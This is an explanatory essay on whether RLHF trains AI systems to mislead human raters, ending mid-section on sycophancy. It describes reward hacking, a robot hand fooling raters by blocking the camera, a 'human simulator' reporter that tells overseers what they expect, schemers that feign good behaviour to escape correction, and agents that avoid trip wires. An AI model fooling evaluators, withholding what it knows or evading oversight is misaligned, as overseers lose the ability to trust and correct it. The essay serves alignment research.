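# Training on Human Approval and Misleading the Rater: The Predictions and the Evidence

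## How human approval becomes a training signal

Developers train chatbots and many other AI systems partly on human approval. People judge a system's outputs, and training then makes the kinds they favour more likely. The main form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People approve of what looks right to them, so a system can win approval by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Before 2022, several researchers predicted that RLHF would encourage the second as a side effect. Since 2024, researchers have tested this prediction on real models and people, and they disagree about the result.

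Before the method was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to a score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. The method is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor perform, but it works only as well as they recognise it.

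### From example answers to a trained policy

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to governors, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia, much like a scraped web page. The standard recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

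The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its model GPT-3 to reproduce them. One limit of this method, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out, is that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

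So the contractors also compared. OpenAI gave them between four and nine answers to the same prompt to rank, and each ranking yields a set of pairs, with a preferred answer in each. (Some projects collect ratings on a scale instead, but training on rankings is the common practice.) Human judgments are far too slow and expensive to score every output during training, so developers fit a second model to them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The fit uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

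$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and the rejected answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

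The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the result, so there is no score above which an answer counts as correct. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If every answer is wrong, the rater (the person the developer pays to judge) still picks one, and the reward model learns from that pick.

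In the formula, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. These random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction looks just like a preference in the data.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, which researchers call the policy because it chooses the outputs, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. No rater needs to read these answers. The objective is

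$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. On average the second term equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty does two jobs: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in its own training. Most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

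The ideal solution to this objective has a known form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the higher-scoring answer ends up about seven times as likely as the other, and with $\beta = 0.5$, about 55 times. The result is the same whether the two points came from better reasoning, a more confident tone, or greater length.

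The method works despite this. Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The gain also extended beyond style. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where an answer should draw only on a text supplied with the prompt. A rater can check such answers against the text.

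### Correctness, approval and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that the training recipe tends to conflate. Correctness is whether an output is right by a standard the rater cannot apply in the time allowed, such as a full test suite for a program or the verdict of several experts with no time limit. Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be right. The reward model's score is a prediction of that judgment. Developers want correct outputs, but they mostly collect human approval and train the policy on the reward model's score.

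Human approval is an imperfect measure of correctness because answers are hard to check. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on shortcuts, overlooked subtle errors, and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. In an early summarization project, raters thought well of summaries that the researchers found fairly poor. When Stiennon and colleagues took up the same task, they wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely taste and not error, but these were short summaries of Reddit posts, which are about as easy to check as anything a language model writes. Raters also judge answers to questions that other people asked, and Ouyang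 and colleagues concede that raters may misread what the user wanted.

The score approximates human approval imperfectly. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Both figures are quite good, since the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. But an average can hide a consistent bias. When Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, they found that their reward model was more biased towards length than the raters were. Where the edit made the summary shorter, humans preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

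The reward model also becomes less accurate as training goes on, because the policy's answers gradually stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy's score keeps rising even though its behaviour no longer matches what people prefer.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its training score without getting better at what the score should measure. If the policy exploits a quirk of the reward model alone, people can usually see that the output is bad and reject it. If it exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from the raters, the output may mislead people too. Wen and colleagues consider the second case more harmful but harder to bring about, because training exposes the policy only to the score, and a trick that works on the reward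 model must also work on human readers.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The law implies that approval may be a decent guide to correctness before a model is trained on it, and a poorer guide once training increases it.

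This can happen in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so some of the tallest recruits will be tall but not skilled. This is the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, and it makes the gains smaller than they look. In the "extremal" form, optimization leads outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated, and the relationship between them can change abruptly.

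Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the policy then trained against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept climbing. The large model's score, which stood for what people really think, went up and then came down. For reinforcement learning it followed

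$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ as fitted constants. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the regressional form alone would have slowed the rise without ever reversing it, so something else was at work as well. In this set-up the drift penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It bought no better trade-off between drift and quality, although the result may depend on the settings. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same shape with human judges. A little optimization improved their summaries. A lot of it made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

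More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the drift that the developer allows. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles the logarithm, and so raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges. Neither study therefore covers judges who are wrong in a consistent direction. More comparisons from the same raters should bring the score closer to those raters' approval, but they leave approval as far from correctness as it was.

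In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, where it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are.

### Counting the mistakes

Three rates measure the gap between approval and correctness. The approval rate is the share of outputs that people judge correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct. The evaluation error rate is the share of all human judgments that are mistaken, whether the person accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one.

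An invented example shows how they change. Of 100 answers, 50 are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones. They also approve 40% of the wrong ones before training and 60% after. The last column shows a different case, in which training corrects 20 of the wrong answers and doesn't make the rest more convincing.

| | Before training | After: wrong answers more convincing | After: 20 wrong answers corrected |
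|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Right answers approved | 45 | 45 | 63 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Evaluation error rate | 25% | 35% | 19% |

Approval rises from 65 to 75 in both cases. In the middle column, correctness is unchanged and mistaken judgments rise from 25 to 35. A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell this from the real improvement in the right column. Approval also becomes weaker evidence of correctness in the middle column, where 69% of approved answers were right before training (45 of 65) and 60% are right afterwards (45 of 75).

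The false positive rate can rise even if no single answer has become more deceptive. If training corrects the blatant errors and leaves the subtle ones, the remaining wrong answers will be harder to spot on average. Wen and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment uses all of these measures, therefore computed the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Who judges the outputs also matters. Raters are paid to assess them, usually under instructions and often under time pressure. Users judge answers to their own questions while using the product, by clicking a thumbs-up or picking one of two replies. Automated graders are programs or models that score outputs in place of a person, and their blind spots may differ from a person's. Companies now train on a mixture of human and automated judgments, but Lambert notes that the proportions are unknown for the latest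 models.

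## What was predicted before 2022

The people who built RLHF were among the first to warn about it. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, each wrote about what might go wrong when a system learns from a judge who cannot check everything. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Their warnings contain several predictions rather than a single one that RLHF teaches models to deceive, and evidence for the mildest is very weak evidence for the most alarming.

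### Four claims

The warnings sort into four claims, which assume more and more about the model.

| Claim | What training does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Displaced errors | Errors become rarer where raters look, and persist or multiply where they don't | Error counts in checked and unchecked places, before and after training |
| 2. Convincing errors | People accept wrong outputs more often | Approval of wrong outputs to the same questions, before and after training |
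| 3. Withheld knowledge | The model represents the truth internally but reports what the rater would believe | A sign that the model has the right answer, from its internal workings or from another way of asking |
| 4. Planned deception | The model has an aim of its own and misleads its trainers to further it | Signs of the plan itself, such as reasoning about how to escape correction |

Errors can move to places raters don't check without becoming more convincing. Suppose raters read an essay's argument but never look up the page numbers in its references. Nothing in training rewards correct page numbers, so they might fall from 80% right to 50% right while training changes everything else. The essay then has more errors, but a wrong page number is no harder to catch than before, because the raters always accepted them.

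The distinction is less clear when one output contains several errors. Suppose raters check the dates in a summary but not the names. Before training, a summary gets a date and a name wrong, and the rater rejects it. After training, the date is right, the name is still wrong, and the rater approves. The summary is still wrong but more convincing, though training only corrected a mistake. The convincing-errors claim therefore has a mild form, in which training removes errors that raters would notice, and a stronger form, in which it adds something persuasive, such as an assured tone or made-up evidence. Both can raise the false positive rate, even when researchers compute it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

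A model can make convincing errors without withholding knowledge. It can learn a firm tone from its raters' choices even when it has no internal representation of the right answer. Similarly, a student who has noticed that examiners like confident prose can write confidently about a battle without knowing who won it.

Withheld knowledge doesn't require a plan. A model's internal calculations might contain the right answer while its output matches what the rater expects, because training shaped the output that way. Such a model would give the same answer if training were over, and would do nothing to protect itself from correction. In planned deception, the model has a further aim, and good ratings are a means to it. Ajeya Cotra called such models "schemers" in 2021, distinguishing them from "saints" and "sycophants". A schemer might answer every question correctly throughout training, so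 the strongest claim could be true even if raters saw no convincing errors.

The claims also differ in whether training or the model finds the judge's weaknesses. Training tries many variations and keeps whatever scores well, so a line of reasoning that has nothing to do with fooling anyone can survive because it happens to exploit a flaw in the judge's method. Inspecting the model would then reveal no plan to deceive. The model itself looks for ways to mislead only under planned deception.

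### Three hard cases

The best-known early example appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The hand was at the wrong depth, which is hard to see in a flat video, so this was a displaced error. It was also a convincing one, because the clips looked like success. Training could produce this behavior without any plan to deceive, although OpenAI's description of such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators" suggests one. Some clips would have shown the hand in front of the object by chance, and raters' preference for those clips would have been enough to reinforce the behavior. This was hardly a case of withheld knowledge, because although the policy may well have had the object's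 position among its inputs, nobody asked it to report anything.

OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This favours the modest reading, because the behaviour depended on a specific limit on what raters could see and stopped when they could see better.

Programs are harder to classify. Raters might test a program on only two or three simple inputs. One program handles those inputs but crashes on an empty list, which is an ordinary bug that the raters never penalised. Another recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. This looks much more like cheating, but it doesn't show that the model withheld knowledge, because the model may be unable to write a working program. One could ask the same model to pick the correct program out of two, or to write one when stored answers would not be rewarded. If it succeeds, it becomes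 plausible that the model withheld knowledge, but showing that it planned against its trainers would still require separate evidence.

By contrast, a single invented statistic supports none of the four claims, even though it looks like deception. Suppose a model backs up a wrong answer by claiming that 73% of surgeons agree, when no such survey exists. A person who did this would be lying, but language models invent facts even before they receive any human feedback. If fabricated figures became more common during training because numbers impress raters, that would be a case of convincing errors. If the model's internal state also marked the figure as unfounded, it would be a case of withheld knowledge as well.

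### What an overseer fails to see

The warnings of 2016 were mostly about errors being moved to where the rater would not see them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well on both. It doesn't need to understand the user to do this, because the signal is the same whether the mess is hidden or gone.

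As a remedy, they proposed combining occasional thorough reviews with frequent, easily collected signals. If the thorough review determines the real reward, the robot has to learn which of these signals predict it. Hiding a mess makes the user's first reaction useless as a predictor, so the robot would do better to leave messes in view. On this argument, rare but reliable approval could encourage openness. But the argument assumes that the thorough review finds the mess. If an expert would still miss it after several hours, the robot loses nothing by hiding it.

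Amodei and colleagues thought that the simple systems of the time might not show such problems, or that developers could fix them as they came up. They expected more trouble as agents and their environments grew more complex. Developers might plant weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch a system that exploits its reward, but they noted that a sufficiently capable agent could deceive them by recognizing the trip wire, avoiding it on purpose, and continuing to do harm in less obvious ways.

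In the same year, Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, reached a more surprising result by supposing that the overseer is smarter than the system in training and makes good decisions. In his example, the system has to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with some changes. The system needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer might have to compare the drawing with every picture in existence to catch it.

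The overseer therefore has to know more than the system about whether a particular output is good, which greater general intelligence doesn't guarantee. The system has a built-in advantage because the computation that produced the output is evidence about its quality. The problem can arise at any level of capability, as long as making something is easier than checking it, so Christiano's argument assumes less than most of the later ones. It predicts that errors will move to where the overseer can't see them. Drawing a derivative picture is not the same as making a false report, although it does involve some withheld knowledge, since a trace of the copying exists somewhere in the system and the overseer doesn't receive it.

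Christiano's preferred response was to show the overseer how the system arrived at its output. Sometimes that is easy. If the system consulted a certain painting, its developers can show the overseer which one. But a network that memorised the painting during training consults nothing, so they have no such record to show. The system could be trained to point out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it learned from, but a helpful disclosure may lower the rating, so the goal of informing the overseer conflicts with the goal of being rated highly. Christiano also foresaw outputs that exploit the overseer's biases and blind spots. He hoped transparency would help there too, because an overseer who learns how an output exploits a bias can correct for it. Having the system imitate a better artist doesn't avoid the difficulty, because some program must then learn to tell the artist's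 original work from the system's copies, which requires the same search through every existing picture.

Taylor (2016) listed this problem, under the name informed oversight, among eight research topics for alignment. The task is to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the condition a more formal shape. A system A chooses an output $y$ with true value $U(y)$, and an overseer gives it the reward $B(y)$. Rewarding A in this way is safe if A cannot predict any gap between the two:

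$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(y)-B(y)\;\big|\;\text{what A knows}\,\big]=0\quad\text{for every } y \text{ that A could choose}$$

Consistent mistakes by the overseer break this condition if A has any way of picking up the pattern.

Arbital illustrates the gap with puzzles. In one, A solves a Sudoku but hands over only part of the solution. Even if the overseer is the better player, it may be unable to tell whether this part belongs to any complete solution, because most of the solutions it finds won't match. A can settle this by showing the rest. In another puzzle, A has to produce cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. There is no short proof that a picture contains no message, so the overseer has to score all the pictures alike, and A gains nothing by being honest. But anyone who finds a message can prove it is there by showing it, so in cases like this the overseer needs a critic with a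 reason to look for faults.

### Judges whom a system can persuade

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the concern that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. It proposes that two copies of a system debate in front of a human judge, each criticizing the other's answers. The judge rewards the copy that gave the most true and useful information.

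They explained the idea through an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Write $H(q,x)=1$ if the human accepts $x$ as an answer to question $q$. Training a single system on approval is then a search for an answer that satisfies

$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)=1$$

In complexity theory the checker never accepts a false proof, so any accepted $x$ settles the question. A human checker does accept false proofs now and then, and the search has no reason to prefer a sound one. This is the convincing-errors claim in a single line. Debate changes the condition to

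$$\exists x\,\forall y.\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

so that an answer must survive every objection $y$ that an opponent can raise.

Debate then depends on whether objections work. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they called an empirical matter. Their main doubt was about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, a correct rebuttal may fail. They suspected that judges above some threshold of ability would be good enough, but did not know whether people are above it. They had in mind systems much stronger than their judges, like a Go program whose moves a novice cannot assess.

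A small experiment in the same work illustrates how a search can concentrate errors where a judge is weakest. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, while the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the liar's successes clustered on a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rules, which let players reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to the dark spot that rules out an 8. No person was deceived, and the liar was a search algorithm with full access to the judge.

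Leike, Krueger and colleagues were more hopeful about human judgment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They based their programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a bare "yes" to a hard question, which gives the judge nothing to evaluate. They argued that asking for an explanation restores the advantage, since an explanation is usually easier to assess than to produce. But training could also make the explanation more convincing without making it more accurate, which is the problem Irving and colleagues started with.

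Leike and colleagues proposed training simpler systems as assistants for tasks that people can't judge unaided. To judge a novel, for example, a person might rely on one assistant's plot summary and another's report on the characters. If the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, the next system may push that aspect in an arbitrary and unwanted direction. This is the plainest form of the displaced-errors claim, and it doesn't require the system to be able to persuade anyone. Leike and colleagues suggested having another system check the list of aspects for omissions, and left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

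They did not predict whether greater capability would help or hurt overall. More capable systems are more likely to find surprising ways to score well, but they may also be better at avoiding unsafe outcomes, and may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation that make human intentions easier to teach. Leike and colleagues thought that a better reward model could in principle stop systems from exploiting its faults, but called the question of whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

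Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) extended the convincing-errors claim from a training run to a whole society. He contrasted easily measured goals, such as persuading someone or lowering the number of reported crimes, with the goals people really have, such as helping someone find out what is true or preventing crime. Trial and error works well for the easily measured goals. A campaign can test a hundred messages and keep the ones that win a person's vote. The same method can't help that person work out whether their vote will bring about the society they want, because no quick measurement shows whether a message helped.

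The argument in this part of the essay is that ordinary machine learning gets steadily better at hitting measurable targets, the targets diverge from what people want, and human reasoning slowly loses its ability to notice and correct the gap. This does not require a single superhuman system. A separate part of the essay considers the possibility that training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. That is planned deception, and it requires systems that can understand their situation and act on it over time. Raters' weaknesses alone do not produce those abilities.

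Two works from 2021 offered ways to describe convincing errors without deciding what a model intends. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind took a definition of deception from the study of animal signals. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would make sense only if something false were true. By this definition, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes is deceptive, and a chatbot that gains approval from a person's false belief could be too. They attributed such behaviour to objectives that designers accidentally specify badly. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the word "lies" for falsehoods that some process actively selects for. This definition also attributes the falsehoods to the training process and leaves the model's motives open.

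Evans and colleagues also distinguished truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what one believes. A system can be honest and wrong, or can say something true that it doesn't believe. They favoured truthfulness as a standard, partly because outsiders can check statements against the world without knowing what a system believes. That standard is less useful for the third claim, because withholding knowledge is a failure of honesty, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a mistake by checking statements alone.

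### The human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, gave the clearest account of withheld knowledge. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted video and choose actions after which the diamond still appears to be there. A thief could fool them by taking the diamond and putting a screen in front of the camera, much as the robot hand fooled its raters. To predict the video correctly, the system may have to represent the screen and the theft, and the problem is how to get it to report them.

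The obvious approach is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers for cases where they are confident of the truth. At least two kinds of reporter would match these answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

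The translator and the simulator give identical answers on every training case where the person is right. When the person would be fooled, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that all is well. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get 200 of them wrong in ways that one could predict from how people reason. A perfect translator contradicts those 200 labels and is penalised for each, while a perfect simulator contradicts none. Training would therefore favour the component that models the rater over the one that reports the truth, provided that training can find both.

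More careful labeling reduces the simulator's advantage, but even if every label were right, the training data would not show which reporter the developers had trained. Using experts with better tools also helps, because a reporter that simulates them goes wrong only where they would. In those cases it still misleads in the same way.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed training methods and looked for any plausible story in which each one fails. Their proposals kept running into the human simulator, but they did not predict that ordinary training would produce one. Whether a network would find it easier to simulate a person or to translate its own knowledge is a separate question, and they discussed ways to make training favour the translator. The scenario also requires a capable model, one that knows something its raters don't and can predict their beliefs in detail. The model doesn't need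 an aim, because the simulator is a function from videos to expected beliefs and would keep saying that the diamond is safe even if it had nothing to gain.

### What experiments had shown by the end of 2021

By then, actual systems had produced displaced errors and, in the case of the robot hand, a convincing error. None of the results amounted to withheld knowledge or planned deception, and several were milder than they sound when retold.

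Some predictions concerned the reward model alone. Leike and colleagues reproduced a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. This misled no one, because no person was watching the agent. Fresh human feedback during training can correct this kind of failure.

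In text tasks, the raters' own habits influenced what the models learned. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgments for each. Raters chose the best of four summaries. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though nothing in their design required it. Raters strongly favoured the results. In the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per system, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles.

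| The copying model against | Raters preferred the copying model (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries by the rival, out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% / 91% | 6 / 6 |
| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% / 80% | 8 / 19 |
| A model trained on imitation, then on feedback | 80% / 74% | 11 / 20 |
| Summaries written by people | 96% / 84% | not checked |
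| The first three sentences of the text | 45% / 40% | not checked |

In the two bottom rows, raters surprisingly preferred the machine's copying to human-written summaries by a wide margin, and liked a crude rule that copies the opening of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues noted that raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. This partly explains the result, but not why raters preferred copying to human-written summaries. The team added that some raters were probably judging summaries by whether they were copied, since it takes seconds to see whether a sentence appears in the source and much longer to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful. The team didn't catch this habit, and collecting labels while the model was still training had made quality control harder.

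The outcome here was close to the opposite of the robot hand's, though the two cases are sometimes grouped together. Training on a lazy check made the summaries far more accurate but worse at everything the check ignored, such as condensing the text or putting it in new words. The case is therefore evidence for displaced errors, if a poor summary counts as an error, but not for convincing errors in the sense of false statements that people believe. It also shows that a rater's shortcut can favor accurate answers, since copying happened to be a good sign of accuracy and remained one after the models learned to exploit it.

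Ziegler and colleagues also warned that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of raters who trained it, because a win shows only that training has fitted the model to those raters' judgments. On the Reddit task, a researcher and a rater chose the same summary only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% expected from guessing.

The prediction closest to the stronger form of convincing errors came from the WebGPT paper, published by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2021. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered open-ended questions with quoted sources, so that raters could judge whether each claim was supported without researching the topic from scratch. Raters preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. But the team warned that a capable enough model would pick sources that raters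 find convincing, even where those sources don't fairly reflect the evidence. They thought they could already see signs of this, and expected it to get worse with stronger models and more contested subjects. Such an answer can pass every check the rater makes, because each quotation is real and supports the sentence it follows, even though the answer omits the opposing evidence.

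## The argument that approval training rewards convincing errors

Whether the early signs in WebGPT point to a general effect depends on an argument that Christiano, Irving and others had made in pieces before 2022. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Raters make mistakes that lean in a consistent direction.
2. The reward model learns those mistakes.
3. Optimization finds outputs that exploit them.
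4. These outputs fool people as well as the reward model.
5. Gains in correctness do not outweigh the effect.

The conclusion needs all five, and each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Errors that lean one way

Noisy ratings are usually defended on the grounds that noise averages out. This is true of random noise, but not of a liking for an assured tone that most raters share. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 90% of the time, and random misclicks reverse a fifth of their choices. The better answer then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0, but the better answer stays ahead, and more comparisons make its lead more certain.

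Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both kinds of error in two public collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They paired nearly identical items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

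Swings like these would average out if erratic raters were as likely to score too high as too low. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the errors tend in one direction, but it doesn't show which group is right, because there are no correct harm ratings to compare against, and someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing erratic raters would improve a reward model.

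For convincing errors, the effect of wording matters more. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points, although only three pairs of prompts were this close in meaning. A policy has complete control over the wording of its answers, so if wording affects people's ratings of answers in the same way, the policy can gain approval without changing the content.

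Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant did not notice or did not say so. One participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

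The experiment showed that people can produce a fluent reason for either answer, so a written justification is a poor check on whether a rater understood what they approved. The 91% figure is not an error rate, because the answers were swapped after people had chosen. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, so the recorded label would have been the one the person meant.

Neither study measured how often raters misjudge facts. But together with the earlier projects, in which raters favoured copied sentences and judged poor summaries to be good, the two studies make the premise hard to deny for outputs that are contested or slow to check. The premise is probably false for sums that any rater can do in their head.

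### What the reward model picks up

With enough data and capacity, a reward model reproduces the average bias in the choices it learned from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and compare the answers $y_1$ that agree with the answers $y_0$ that correct the user. The deciding quantity is the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement:

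$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when $B$ is positive.

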